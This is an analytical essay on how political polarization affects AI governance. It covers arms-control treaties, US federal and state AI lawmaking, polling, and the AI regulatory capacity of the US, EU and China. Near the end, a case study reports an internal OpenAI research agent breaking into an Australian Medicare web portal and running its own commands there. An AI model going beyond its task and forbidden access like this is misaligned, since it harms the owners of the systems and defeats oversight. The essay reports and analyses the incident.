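In a survey experiment published in 2022, the political scientist Rachel Myrick prompted a random selection of British respondents to think about polarization in the United States. The prompt caused them to rate the relationship between the two countries less favourably than respondents who had not received it. But the respondents were ordinary citizens of a close ally, and their reactions to a survey prompt may have little in common with how officials in Beijing decide whether to trust an American promise.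 In her book *Polarization and International Politics* (2025), Myrick argues more broadly that extreme partisanship deprives democracies of advantages they used to have, such as consistent foreign policies and believable commitments.

Another of Myrick's studies, *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021), tests the theories that a foreign threat brings rival groups together. She analysed congressional speeches and opinion polls, and ran an experiment that emphasized a security threat from China. Threats did little to reduce polarization, and people interpreted them largely through the party politics of the time. A race with China over AI may therefore not unite Americans behind a common policy, whether to build faster or to negotiate.

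Stephen Chaudoin, Helen Milner and Dustin Tingley disputed that American foreign policy had become so divided. *The Center Still Holds* (2010) found that the parties in Congress still often voted together on foreign policy. Its data end well before the Iran agreement, but the finding is a reason not to assume that hostility over domestic issues always extends to foreign ones.

### SALT II and New START

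Two nuclear treaties show how hard it is to blame party division for a failure. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in June 1979. It limited each country to 2,400 long-range missile launchers and bombers, and later to 2,250, but the Senate never voted on it.

Party division was not the main reason the Senate never approved the SALT II treaty. Democrats held 58 seats, nine short of two-thirds, so Carter needed Republican votes, but Democrats were also split. Henry Jackson, a Democrat, was one of the treaty's fiercest opponents. When the Foreign Relations Committee approved it by 9 votes to 6, two Republicans voted in favour and two Democrats against. Some senators doubted that the United States could check Soviet compliance after it lost its listening posts in Iran in the revolution there. Then the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, and Carter asked the Senate to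 postpone the debate. Even a united Senate might well have rejected the treaty after the invasion.

Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed New START in April 2010, when the parties in Congress were much further apart than in 1979. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. The Senate approved it in December by 71 votes to 26, with every Democrat and 13 Republicans in favour. Polarization had not made a treaty impossible, but it may have increased the concessions needed to get one approved. Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernize the nuclear weapons complex. In *The Ratification Premium* (2018), Sarah Kreps, Elizabeth Saunders and Schultz argue that presidents with a reputation for being soft on defence have to make larger concessions to win such votes than hawkish ones do.

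The later history of the two treaties also fits poorly with the idea that bipartisan approval makes an agreement last. The United States and the Soviet Union largely kept to SALT II's limits until 1986, although it was never in force and Ronald Reagan had campaigned against it. New START's extension depended on an election. The Trump administration had not extended the treaty, and Joe Biden did so two days before it would have run out in February 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. An earlier treaty limiting missile defences passed the Senate by 88 votes to 2 in 1972, and George W. Bush withdrew from it thirty years later. Governments seem to keep agreements mainly for as long as they find them useful, and party division is one of several things that can change that judgement.

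### Agreements on AGI

Arms control specialists are mostly pessimistic about an AGI treaty, for reasons that have little to do with party politics. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection of essays from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) broadly agree that traditional arms control does not suit AGI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's chapter gives the fullest explanation.

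Vaynman and Volpe argue that whether countries can verify limits on a technology depends on how easily inspectors can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely it is used in the rest of the economy and the armed forces. Inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so governments can let them in. Military and civilian AI look almost the same and are used in many systems. To check a limit, inspectors might have to see algorithms, training data and plans for use, which would reveal commercial and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe call this combination a "dead zone" for arms control, and think it blocks cooperation "regardless of political conditions". If they are right, two countries would fail to agree even if each were completely united at home.

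Mauricio Baker is more hopeful in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The most advanced AI systems require thousands of specialized chips, which inspectors can count and track. He argues that with enough preparation, checking an AI agreement would be no harder than problems nuclear inspectors have already managed. Governments would first have to develop ways to check how chips are used without exposing secrets, and start an incomplete inspection system that they could expand later. Baker's argument answers part of Vaynman and Volpe's objection, though better algorithms could reduce how many chips a dangerous system needs. The need for preparation also makes domestic politics more important, because somebody has to pay for years of work before there is any treaty.

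Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military AI systems recognizable through separate hardware, safety protocols or digital watermarks. Their precedent is the separation of space rockets from long-range missiles. The superpowers deployed both in similar ways in the 1960s, but by the 1970s the missiles were in hardened underground silos and the space rockets stood above ground, so outsiders could tell them apart. Companies might join the cartel to win government contracts or avoid being shut out of markets. The plan's weakness is that it would mark the systems a government admits are military, while the main worry is those it does not admit to. It would also leave countries free to build AGI.

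The other contributors disagree about whether slowing down would help. Miles Brundage thinks that racing leads companies and governments to neglect safety, and he calls for common standards, verification and incentives. Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives, so a faster and more open race could be safer. James Fearon doubts that AGI would let one nuclear power safely attack another. He worries more that it could help small groups to make weapons of mass destruction or to undermine social cohesion. In the latter case, AI would cause some of the division that makes AI harder to govern.

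Karl Mueller's chapter is the most relevant to withdrawal by a successor government. He points out that leaders can abandon peace agreements and cut off trade, so promises of future benefits are often hard to believe. Such promises work best when the benefits arrive continuously and stop if the recipient cheats. An agreement designed this way would depend less on who wins the next election, because a new president would lose something immediately by leaving. Mueller also expects both the United States and China to change leaders, probably before AGI arrives. Foreign governments that worry about American elections should therefore also worry about China's next leader, whose views they can't learn from a party platform.

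### How far the analogies reach

| | COVID-19 | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Spread worldwide within months | Weapons and treaties both take years | New abilities can arrive within months; software can change purpose within hours |
| Visibility | Deaths fairly visible, most infections hidden | Silos, bombers and reactors mostly visible | Large data centres visible, but not what runs in them |
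| Who holds it | Anyone can carry the virus | Governments | Mostly private companies, plus anyone who can download a capable model |
| Who must cooperate | Almost everybody | A few governments | A few companies and governments at first, many more people as models spread |

The pandemic evidence is about persuading whole populations, so it is of little use for judging how well a government could limit the handful of companies that train the most powerful systems. Those companies can obey a law without trusting their neighbours, and a government can inspect five firms more easily than it can vaccinate 300 million people. COVID-19 becomes a closer analogy once capable models run on ordinary computers, because control would then depend partly on whether millions of users accepted the rules.

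The nuclear analogy suits the early stage better, but it doesn't account for private ownership. A president can order the air force to take a missile out of its silo, but would probably need a law to make a private company stop training a model. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covered private chemical plants, and after the Senate approved it in April 1997, Congress took another eighteen months to pass the law that applied it to those plants.

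## AI lawmaking in a divided United States

By the elections of November 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring companies to test their most capable AI systems or delay their release. An obvious explanation is that Democrats and Republicans are too hostile to each other to agree on one. That is hard to test with one country over one decade, because there is no less polarized United States to compare it with. But the record can still show whether disagreement over AI followed party lines, and whether states controlled by one party did any better at passing such laws.

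### From shared interest to deadlock

AI did not start out as a party issue. According to *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026), members of the House and Senate founded AI caucuses in 2017 and 2019, and state legislators introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022. Congress was already deeply polarized in those years, so polarization alone cannot explain why cooperation was easier then than in 2026. But the stakes were lower, because many of the state bills dealt only with governments' own use of AI.

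In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, sought bipartisan support for federal AI legislation. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, blame him for doing much of the work behind closed doors. No general AI law followed. In October 2023 President Biden acted without Congress, ordering developers of the largest models to share safety test results with the government. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. Congress could still agree on a narrow problem, and in 2025 it passed the Take It Down Act, which makes platforms remove intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. The House vote was 409 to 2.

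In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a large budget bill. Even Ted Cruz, the Republican who had championed the moratorium, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail, so the count exaggerates how united senators were. They also agreed only that states could make rules, not on what the rules should be. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order with much the same aim as the moratorium. According to the Brookings Institution study *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), the order directs the attorney general to challenge state laws that the administration thinks hold back American AI, and threatens to withhold federal infrastructure money from states that don't comply. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so its effect depends largely on the courts.

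The administration then moved some way towards oversight. An order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their most advanced models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). Companies may decline, and the order gave the government no power to block a release. The White House finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Around the start of October, Trump said that several leading developers had accepted voluntary safety principles, including independent audits. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 noted that the agreements set no penalty for breaking them (*美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待*, 2026).

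Members of Congress were discussing two very different AI bills in September 2026. John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar wanted to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them. LaCasse (2026) reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that Cruz took part in the negotiations, and that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic had done much to prompt them. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar instead proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development. Violators would face up to 20 years in prison, according to Basu. Neither bill passed before the election. In late September, only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs looked plausible, according to News From The States' *'Dumbfounds us all'* (2026).

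Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control on 3 January 2027. They could hold 56 Senate seats, according to a letter from Senator Hickenlooper's office (2026). Ending a filibuster takes 60 votes, so they would need four Republicans even if every Democrat supported a bill. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes if every senator votes, which means 11 Republicans, as well as two-thirds of the House. Before the election, Basu predicted that federal consensus was unlikely until early 2029, when Trump's term ends, whichever party won Congress. Londono is more hopeful in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* (2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute. Londono argues that the threat of a veto may push Democrats towards a light-touch law that Trump would sign.

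### What voters want

Democrats and Republicans differ only moderately on AI regulation in general. If hostility between voters were blocking a law, they should want different things from it. The table combines figures from Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Reuters/Ipsos poll that 商傳媒 summarized, and *Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll conducted on 15–16 September.

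| Poll | Respondents | Answer | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research | Americans | Want more regulation of AI | 66% | 74% | 61% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Registered voters | Support stricter government regulation of AI | not given | 80% | 61% |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | "Safety", when asked what they prioritize most in AI | 76% | 80% | 73% |
| *Trump and AI* | 1,007 likely voters | Approve of Trump's handling of AI policy | 19% | 4% | 40% |

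The last two rows come from the same respondents, who divided by party more over Trump than over AI. The parties' voters were 36 points apart on Trump but only 7 points apart on whether safety matters most, a gap that could easily be chance in a sample of that size. Even among Republicans, 42 percent were unsure what they thought of Trump's AI policy.

*Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports AP-NORC Center polling in which 64 percent of respondents thought AI was developing too fast, 27 percent thought the pace about right and 8 percent thought it too slow. About 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half gave the same importance to competing with China. These results probably come from the center's survey of 2,140 adults on 24–28 September,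 which had a margin of error of 2.9 points for the whole sample (AP-NORC Center, 2026).

It is easy to support "more regulation" because the phrase doesn't specify a rule or a tradeoff, but more specific proposals are also popular. *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reported strong support in both parties for a federal AI agency and for safety tests designed by the government. People disagree more when a question mentions the risk of falling behind. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) described a Politico poll in which 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents split over whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps lose the lead. Trump's voters were especially keen to stay ahead of China. Myrick's research on foreign threats suggests that the parties would differ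 in this way.

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reported a small Republican lead in a New York Times/Siena poll on who would handle AI better, while Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 71 percent preferred candidates who supported stricter guardrails, but voters can hold that view without voting against candidates who ignore it. More than half told exit pollsters that "AI and data centers" had been a crucial or major factor in their vote, but that category also includes people who were angry about their electricity bills.

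### How an issue becomes partisan

Politicians and lobbyists can turn a subject into a party issue even if voters mostly agree about it. Jacobson and colleagues studied how this happened with AI in state legislatures. They used a survey of legislators and case studies of laws that some states passed, but did not run an experiment. They looked for four possible triggers of party conflict: how politicians describe the problem, what kind of rule they propose, who testifies, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

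A December 2021 survey emailed to all 7,355 state legislators drew replies from 129 offices in 44 states. Overall, 65 percent of respondents, including members of both parties, wanted to start regulating AI immediately. Its social and ethical risks were a major concern for 76 percent of Democrats and 70 percent of Republicans. But most Republicans preferred looser oversight, and only 38 percent favored formal government regulation, compared with 67 percent of Democrats. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's expertise in AI.

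The survey's sample is too small to rule out moderate differences between the parties. With roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, a gap has to reach about 18 points before it clearly exceeds chance, so a 10-point gap could exist even where Jacobson and colleagues report no significant difference. The response rate was also only 2 percent, and the legislators who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

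The case studies are more informative about how conflict starts.

| Bill | Problem that supporters stressed | Rule | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: risk scores for defendants awaiting trial | Secret formulas | Open the tools to public inspection | Unanimous |
| Illinois, 2019: AI analysis of video job interviews | Privacy and transparency | Tell applicants and get their consent | Bipartisan |
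| Illinois, 2021: amendment on hiring | Racial bias | Report the race of applicants and hires | Some Republicans opposed |
| Colorado, 2021: insurance pricing | Racial discrimination | Insurers test their own systems and report | Party line |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Several, including bias | Pause new purchases by police and schools | Republicans split |

Idaho's bill originally required proof that the risk scores were free of bias. Opponents denied that there was any racial bias, and nobody could say how to certify its absence. The Republican sponsor dropped the requirement and argued for transparency alone, and every member then voted for the bill. The American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, had helped draft the bill because risk scores could replace cash bail. This was the kind of lobbying that Comin and Hobijn studied, though the case made for the bill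 was open government.

Strict rules did not always divide the parties. Colorado's pause on facial recognition was stricter than the insurance law it passed a year earlier, but it won more Republican votes. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce had opposed the insurance bill, while six academics supported the facial recognition bill and only two witnesses opposed it. The bills differed in the problem they addressed, their witnesses and their policy area, so comparing them cannot show which difference mattered most. The study also covers only bills that became law, so it omits any that failed because of party conflict. Its data end in 2022, so it relies on other people's work for its claim that cooperation later faded, partly because AI developers' lobbying became better coordinated.

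Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may be a "pseudo-consensus". Some Republicans may accept a duty to notify people in order to prevent stronger rules, while Democrats accept it as a first step. The Thune–Klobuchar plan could face the same problem. Senators who agree that companies should test their models may disagree about who checks the results and what happens to a company whose model fails.

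Democrats also now have a reason to claim AI as their issue. In his letter, Hickenlooper proposes a select committee on AI partly for "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That may be good strategy, but Republicans would find it harder to vote for the committee's bills. Chris Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, has proposed a joint committee of both parties instead, along with mandatory independent evaluation of leading AI companies (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan in Chuck Schumer Senate Majority Leader*).

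### Rival explanations

Trump's position is the simplest alternative explanation. He opposes anything that might slow AI development, and he can veto a bill. But Congress also failed to pass a general AI law in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was in office and favoured more oversight. A veto holds only if more than a third of one chamber supports it. Presidents can count on that third mainly because of party loyalty, so polarization may be why Trump's opposition is decisive.

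In September, both parties were divided internally over AI, so this was not a simple war of attrition between two united sides. Democrats' demands ranged from tests to a ban. Among Republicans, Thune was negotiating over a safety bill and Senator Josh Hawley was investigating AI's "existential risk", while House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected an emergency moratorium. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a far-right ally of Trump, both called for federal action.

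Industry influence is harder to judge because companies pushed in both directions. The heads of several leading laboratories were asking for a slower pace, but the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had backed Leading the Future, a political fund launched in 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI rules. Trump's allies in Silicon Valley suspected the laboratories of seeking rules that would protect their own dominance. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, told the laboratories to slow themselves down if they were worried, but a company that slows down alone loses ground to those that don't. Legislators who hear opposite requests from the same industry have an easy excuse to wait.

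Congress is also slow by design, and elections slow it further. *Congress returns before midterms, but no action expected on AI* (Shutt, 2026) described a brief September session, after which members would be away campaigning until mid-November. Few legislatures could write a law for a new technology in that time, so the September deadlock is weak evidence about polarization, and the three years since Schumer's attempt are better evidence.

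Genuine uncertainty about the right rule must have played some part. Johnson said he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", and the Idaho legislators' trouble with certifying fairness shows that such worries can be sincere. Uncertainty is a good reason for holding off on bans and detailed standards, but not for failing to require the tests and reports a government would use to find out what the right rule is.

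No study has separated these causes, and it is hard to see how one could, since there is only one Congress to observe at a time. Most of the evidence suggests that polarization hindered lawmaking indirectly. Voters in both parties wanted oversight, and some senators from both were drafting bills to provide it. But a bill needs Republican votes to end a filibuster and more of them to override a veto, and Republicans who cast those votes have to defy a president from their own party.

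### What the states did

Democrats hold California's governorship and large majorities in both houses, so party conflict has little effect on lawmaking there. Even so, in 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models and let the state sue over catastrophic harm. He signed a milder bill in 2025. Uncertainty and industry opposition can therefore delay a law even without polarization, though in California the delay lasted only a year.

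California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November 2026 summary by The Paypers, a trade news site, the act covers developers of frontier AI with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. That maximum is less than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue. Illinois passed a similar law in July 2026, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

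Denford and colleagues asked more generally which states legislate on AI. They collected 385 AI bills from the 2025 sessions and used qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of conditions shared by cases with the same outcome. Activity was high in states with a young population and a Democratic-leaning electorate, and in high-income states with a Democratic governor. California, New York, Illinois, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington had both combinations. Activity was low in states with a Republican-leaning electorate, and in states with an older population and either lower income or a Republican governor. They conclude that some states lack the money and administrative capacity to act, while others have the means but object to regulation on principle.

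Their distinction matches the one between a weak state and an unwilling one, but the evidence for it is limited. Rich states tend to vote Democratic, so the two barriers are hard to tell apart with only 50 cases. The study also counts bills that legislators introduced, and introducing a bill takes little capacity. Virginia counts as an active state, yet its Republican governor vetoed its main AI bill in 2025. Idaho, one of the most Republican states, was the first to regulate risk scores in criminal justice. Research that Jacobson and colleagues cite found that unemployment and inflation explained which states adopted AI laws, but one party's control of the whole state government did not.

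Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin are in the low-activity group, which Denford and colleagues attribute to their older populations and lower incomes. All three also had governments divided between the parties in 2025. Deadlock may have discouraged legislators there from trying to pass AI laws, which would be closer to the effect people fear in Washington. Three states are too few to decide between the explanations, and Nevada, which also had a divided government, counts as an active state.

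### What state law cannot do

Division at the federal level moved part of AI governance to the states. This works fairly well for disclosure, because only a handful of companies build the most capable systems and anyone in the country can read a safety framework published for California. In most of the states that acted, the parties did not need to compromise, so national polarization did not stop these states from regulating companies that serve the whole country.

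Other tasks are beyond a state's power. It cannot control chip exports or govern how the armed forces use AI. It has no intelligence agencies to judge whether a model would help a foreign attacker. Federal agencies also need the right staff to make that judgment. The Constitution forbids states to make treaties, so California cannot sign one on AI with China. States have little power to enforce their rules against a foreign developer that does no business in the country, even if anyone can download its model. The laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to report what they are doing, and do not require them to get permission before releasing a model.

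Congress can also override state laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) describes a bipartisan House proposal of June 2026 that would have written existing federal AI programmes into law and overridden state AI laws for three years. Trump wants to remove state rules and many Democrats want a national standard, so a bargain between them could well include a similar override. If the federal standard were weaker than the state laws it replaced, ending the deadlock would leave AI companies with fewer obligations than they have now.

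## State capacity for AI in the United States, China and the European Union

A reporting law like California's achieves little unless somebody in government can understand the reports and act on them. This capacity is easier to observe than state capacity in general. It has five main parts: technical staff, access to models and the computing power to test them, information from companies, legal power to enforce decisions, and speed. A government can be strong in some of these and weak in others. *Who Can Change Course?* (Tran, 2026) points out that a regulator with wide legal powers may have too few qualified people to use them.

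### The United States

The United States has most of the leading AI companies but only a very small office for testing their products. That office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. The funding ratios differ because some estimates add half of a two-year, $10 million loan, which brings CAISI's budget to $15 million.

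In May 2026, the Washington think tank IFP estimated that a basic version of CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and one that could do everything the administration's AI plan assigns to it would cost $84 million. IFP assumes that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year with overheads, so $15 million would pay for about 43 technical employees if CAISI spent nothing on computing or anything else. To match Britain's spending as a share of the government budget, the United States would have to spend $850 million. IFP campaigns for more spending, but its lower estimate is close to the $27 million that the administration requested for 2027.

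CAISI has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer reports that hostility to Anthropic was part of the reason. His replacement resigned within months, and in November the head of NIST was still filling in. By then the administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials said the administration had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics quoted by ABC News fear that this will politicize the center's findings, while others think it could bring more money and attention.

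In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its test results, and a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reports with the White House. However, NIST lists CAISI assessments of two Chinese models released in June and August, and guidance on responding to incidents. The restriction therefore seems to have applied mainly to results about American models, which Americans use most.

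The federal government's access to AI models depends largely on the companies' goodwill. The federal cybersecurity agency that helps defend power grids and water systems still could not use Anthropic's Mythos weeks after its release, according to IFP, even though Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none from CAISI. This suggests that CAISI found fewer, though companies choose what to list and CAISI may share some findings only in private.

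The US government can still act quickly. In 2026, without a new law, it imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, which took them offline, and it delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. But Transformer describes the decision on Anthropic's models as the outcome of a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI had apparently tested the technology days earlier, but its results seem to have had little influence, and nobody is legally required to follow its advice. The US system lacks what Tran calls "authoritative corrigibility", which means that evidence of a mistake reaches a body with the power to correct it.

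Export controls on chips are harder to enforce because they require inspectors abroad. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The Commerce Department had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The wide range is a sign of weak capacity, since a government cannot judge whether its policy is working if it does not know whether 10,000 or 200,000 chips have got through.

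The government has also lost technologists. In March 2025 it closed 18F, a unit of about 90 people who built software for federal agencies. A few days earlier, 21 employees of the former US Digital Service resigned rather than work for Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency. Their departure left fewer officials able to judge what a contractor or an AI company told them, though it did not directly weaken the testing of advanced models, because these people mostly improved websites and benefit systems. In December 2025 the administration announced a "Tech Force" to recruit about 1,000 technologists, mostly for two-year terms. Recruitment was difficult even before the losses. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* attributes this to rigid rules for ranking and interviewing applicants, and to job protections that make agencies reluctant to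 hire. The institute is close to Trump and wants to make officials easier to fire, but doing so might also drive away specialists who saw what happened to Burns.

### The European Union

The EU has given its regulators much stronger legal powers. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models itself, restrict their sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of $50 billion could be fined up to $1.5 billion, while New York's RAISE Act allows at most $1 million for a first violation.

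The Commission puts the AI Office's staff at more than 125. That is large compared with CAISI's, but only some of these employees supervise powerful models, because the office also promotes AI research and adoption. It has had its full powers for only a few months, too short a time to judge whether it will use them against a large American company. It may also face opposition from Washington. NIST lists guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" among CAISI's duties, so some of the small American budget for AI expertise goes towards resisting rules like Europe's.

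Member states are responsible for most other parts of the EU's AI Act. Their authorities are supposed to check AI systems used in hiring, credit and other sensitive areas, but many governments missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for naming those authorities. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for such high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. It said that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Companies and the American government had also been pressing for weaker rules, which may have influenced the proposal too.

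This is some evidence that a union of 27 governments finds it harder to carry out a law than to pass one. But the delays concern the uses of AI that national authorities supervise. The rules that a single office in Brussels enforces for the most capable models took effect on schedule in August 2025. Division among the member states therefore matters less for those models than one would expect from the number of governments.

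### China

China's central government can write rules quickly. It published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023, and the final version took effect in August. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register before launching them. Provincial offices of the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, examine applications before sending them to Beijing. By March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services. Officials therefore see a model before the public does, which no American law requires.

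Provincial governments carry out other central directives very unevenly. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, called for more than 70 percent uptake of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Beijing, Shanghai and a few coastal provinces have most of the country's AI companies and engineers. Poorer provinces have often tried to catch up by building data centres. *MIT Technology Review* reported in March 2025, citing Chinese outlets, that up to 80 percent of the newly built computing capacity was unused. A few months later Xi Jinping asked officials whether every province really needed to develop AI and computing power. Local leaders win promotion by showing that they have followed the central government's priorities, and they can do this by building a data centre even if nobody uses it.

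Outsiders cannot verify how strict the registration process is. The regulator lists the services it has approved but gives no full account of those it has refused, the tests they failed or how many qualified people examined them. Much of the required testing concerns forbidden political content, so even rigorous testing might not show whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Tran found that English-language coverage of Chinese finance, implementation and feedback is patchy. He rightly treats a question as open when evidence is missing, because outsiders cannot distinguish a capable agency that publishes nothing from an incapable one.

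Foreign governments can download and test Chinese models whose developers release the weights, as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has done. These tests show how the finished model behaves, but not what Chinese officials knew about it or whether those officials could have stopped its release.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | CAISI: $10–15 million a year, no permanent head | AI Office: more than 125 staff, many with other duties | Spread over ministries, state laboratories and provinces; no reliable count |
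| Access to models | Voluntary, for up to 30 days before release | Legal right to test since August 2026 | Assessment before public launch |
| Information from companies | No general federal duty; some state laws | Documentation and reports of serious incidents required by law | Registration required; most details secret |
| Power to enforce | Export controls can block access | Fines of up to 3 percent of revenue; limits on sale | Officials can refuse or remove a service |
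| Speed | Days, when the president's advisers agree | Over five years from the first draft to fines for model developers | Four months from draft to binding rules |

The United States probably has the most expertise per employee, the EU has the clearest legal powers, and China requires the earliest review of new public services, so no single ranking follows. All three do most of their checking when a company releases a model, but an unreleased model can also do damage.

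### The Medicare breach

On 19 June 2026 an AI agent that OpenAI was using internally broke into a web portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from nearly 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent's task was to research medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian agency, it found a way to run its own commands on the Medicare server. It read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

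| Stage | Dates in 2026 | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI has recorded it but has not told the agency | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| The agency has the email but the prime minister's office does not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI sent its warning to an inbox for public tips at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed it almost 36 hours later in a daily check and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. Australia's AI Safety Institute and its national cybersecurity coordinator also learned of the breach only after nine days.

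The Australian government's review, PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, judged OpenAI's first disclosure inadequate in timing and method. It also found that the government's procedures were suited to attacks by malicious hackers but were not designed to recognize a new kind of incident. Officials were unsure how unusual the case was, so they did not consider its wider consequences early on.

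Perfect coordination in Canberra would have saved at most 9 of the 92 days. A duty to report within 72 hours of discovery, as in New York, would have saved 26 days if it had covered this incident and required OpenAI to inform Australia. The voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, and OpenAI has signed that code. Neither rule would have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI had apparently not found the breach in its own records. Better monitoring of the portal might have shortened that period, because Services Australia's systems also failed to alert anyone in June. China gives most network operators only four hours to report a significant cyber incident, but they can't report an intrusion until they notice it.

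The three powers' checks on new releases might not have caught this agent, because OpenAI had not released it. The case is therefore better evidence about governments' access to information than about cohesion. To learn of the breach sooner, the Australian government needed a legal right to what the company knew and its own means of detection, rather than more trust among Australians.

Australia had modest leverage after the event. OpenAI apologized in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney in October, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, did not (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). By 10 November the government had accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting, but the review created no new duty, according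 to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). The government plans an AI safety law for 2027.

### Fewer recorded incidents

The Medicare breach in Australia was not publicly known until September, so earlier counts of public AI incidents would have missed it. International comparisons also miss incidents that have not been made public. In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) compared ten rich democracies between 2016 and 2024, using a public database of AI incidents compiled largely from news reports. He measured administrative capacity with the United Nations' Online Service Index, which rates how much government business people can do online.

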